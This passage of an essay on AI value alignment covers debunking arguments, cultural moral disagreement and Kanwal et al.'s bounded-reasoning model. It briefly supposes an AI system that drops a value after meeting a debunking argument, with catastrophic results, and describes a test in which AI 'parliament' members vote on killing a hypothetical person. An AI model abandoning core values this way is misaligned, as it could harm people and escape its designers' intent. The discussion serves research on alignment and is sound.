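Constructivists reply that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so evolution could not have led us away from some independent truth. Dale and Saad doubt this removes the problem. Suppose moral facts are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. Someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong might drop this belief after learning how it evolved, so evidence about its origin would still count against it.

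The best reply is to correct particular values instead of rejecting them all. An argument against every moral value also undermines any principle a designer might use instead of intuitions, so it gives no reason to prefer that principle. More limited arguments challenge only specific values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, so a designer can use other values to correct them. In an explicit calculus, a designer could reduce the weight on species and see which verdicts changed. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to reject tribal bias might also abandon the belief that friends and family matter.

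Dale and Saad also describe a dilemma for AI systems that learn by imitation. If the people a system imitates respond badly to debunking arguments, it won't learn to respond well. If designers look for people who respond well, the experts they find will disagree with each other, write imprecisely and provide too few examples. A system whose values matched human values in training might then change its values when it first encounters such an argument in use. They think it is safer for AI to change its values too little than too much, because a powerful system that wrongly abandoned a value could cause a catastrophe.

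One proposal is a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. To test it, researchers could invent evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. If the rules required consensus, a single vote against the killing would block it, and the parliament would pass the test.

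Doing nothing is a sensible default for decisions that can wait, but a car approaching a yellow light must either stop or continue. A calculus with fixed weights avoids the danger differently because no argument can change its values. That also means a good argument can't improve it unless someone changes the weights.

### One setting or many

Correcting a value is harder when a whole culture defends it. Suppose a mining company uses an AI system to choose job applicants in two countries. Most people in country A think women should be free to work in mines, while most people in country B think this is wrong.

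1. Some moral disagreements between cultures would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.
2. An AI system that serves such cultures must have either one setting or several local ones.
3. One setting imposes a moral view on some of the cultures.
4. Local settings endorse whatever each culture accepts.
5. Therefore, the system must either impose a view on some cultures or endorse whatever is locally accepted.

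If the company's system ignores sex everywhere, it contradicts the view of most people in B, and if it excludes women everywhere, it contradicts the view of most people in A. If its settings vary by location, it rejects women in B, including those who consider the exclusion unjust.

A relativist can accept local settings, because relativism holds that right and wrong depend on the culture, so the exclusion is right in B. But then a woman in B who calls it unjust is mistaken by definition, as was anyone who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it. Relativism does not guarantee tolerance either. If A's morality requires its companies to oppose sex discrimination everywhere, a relativist must say that the company is right, by A's standards, to impose its view on B.

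A universalist can accept a single setting, because overruling the majority in B is justified if the exclusion is wrong everywhere. Universalists can also question how deep the disagreement is. If people in B oppose women's employment only because they think mines are more dangerous for women, evidence could change their minds. Other differences may be local practices that a single principle allows, like the customs for joining a main road. The risk of a single setting is that a company that is wrong about what is universal will spread its mistake to every country where it operates.

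The philosopher Iason Gabriel offers a political answer, which seems the best of the three. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory. One approach is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already support for different reasons. Another, which comes from Rawls, is to work out what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be a woman in B would have a strong reason to reject the exclusion. A third approach is to combine people's views, for example by voting.

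In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticize accounts of alignment that neglect the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people affected. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly treats alignment as a question of governance, which involves asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it. The mining company's system might suit the employer and the majority in B while failing the women who apply.

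The political answer gives the company a better justification than claiming that its own morality is true. It still imposes a moral view, because it depends on the premise that people are free and equal, which some defenders of the exclusion would deny. Countries can agree on a principle such as fairness and still disagree about whether it applies to jobs in mines. But imposing a few basic principles and leaving other matters to local settings would overrule fewer people's convictions than imposing a complete morality.

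### More capacity instead of imitation

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) object to copying human judgments because people judge with limited time, information and attention, and a system that imitates them may reproduce those limits. They argue that alignment should focus on the capacity for moral reasoning, which grows in people as they gain more resources.

They measure this capacity in two ways. Breadth, b, is the number of people or other entities that a system represents separately, plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps for which the system follows the consequences of an action. In their simplest model, the two must fit within a budget B:

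c₁b + c₂bHᵖ ≤ B

The first term is the resources needed to represent the situation, and the second is the resources needed to work out what happens. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive, and p is at least 1. If all three are 1 and the budget is 120, a breadth of 10 allows a depth of 11, a breadth of 20 allows 5, and a breadth of 40 allows 2. A system that considers more people therefore can't look as far ahead.

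Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with an invented social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The five users and the six links between them give a full breadth of 11. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarization at once but cause resentment, which spreads through the network. The scores below are negative because they count polarization and disagreement as losses, so the score closer to zero is better.

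| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A system that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because it misses most of the later resentment. The result is about 0.32 worse in the long run than sanctioning only the extremists. Kanwal and colleagues call this loss "moral regret". Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the system treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it has to sanction all of them or none, so it can't sanction only the extremists however far ahead it looks.

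On this view, people who share the same values can disagree because they divide their limited reasoning differently. Kanwal and colleagues also interpret moral theories as ways of saving effort. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object, consider a few in great depth. Virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions without looking ahead. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, but the idea could explain some cultural disagreements without assuming that basic values differ.

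A designer can't use the framework to choose values. It assumes a known formula for how good each outcome is, and Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values. Their example counts disagreement between linked users as bad. Someone who values open argument would reject this, and looking further ahead would not change their mind. If the formula is wrong, a system with more capacity would only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

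Setting the goal therefore still requires human judgment, but researchers could find out which judgments to trust by showing the ten-step forecast to people who want to sanction the connector. If these people changed their minds, a system whose answer had differed from their first intuition would have been right by their own standards. If they did not, they may care about something that the formula leaves out, and the designer should ask them what it is.
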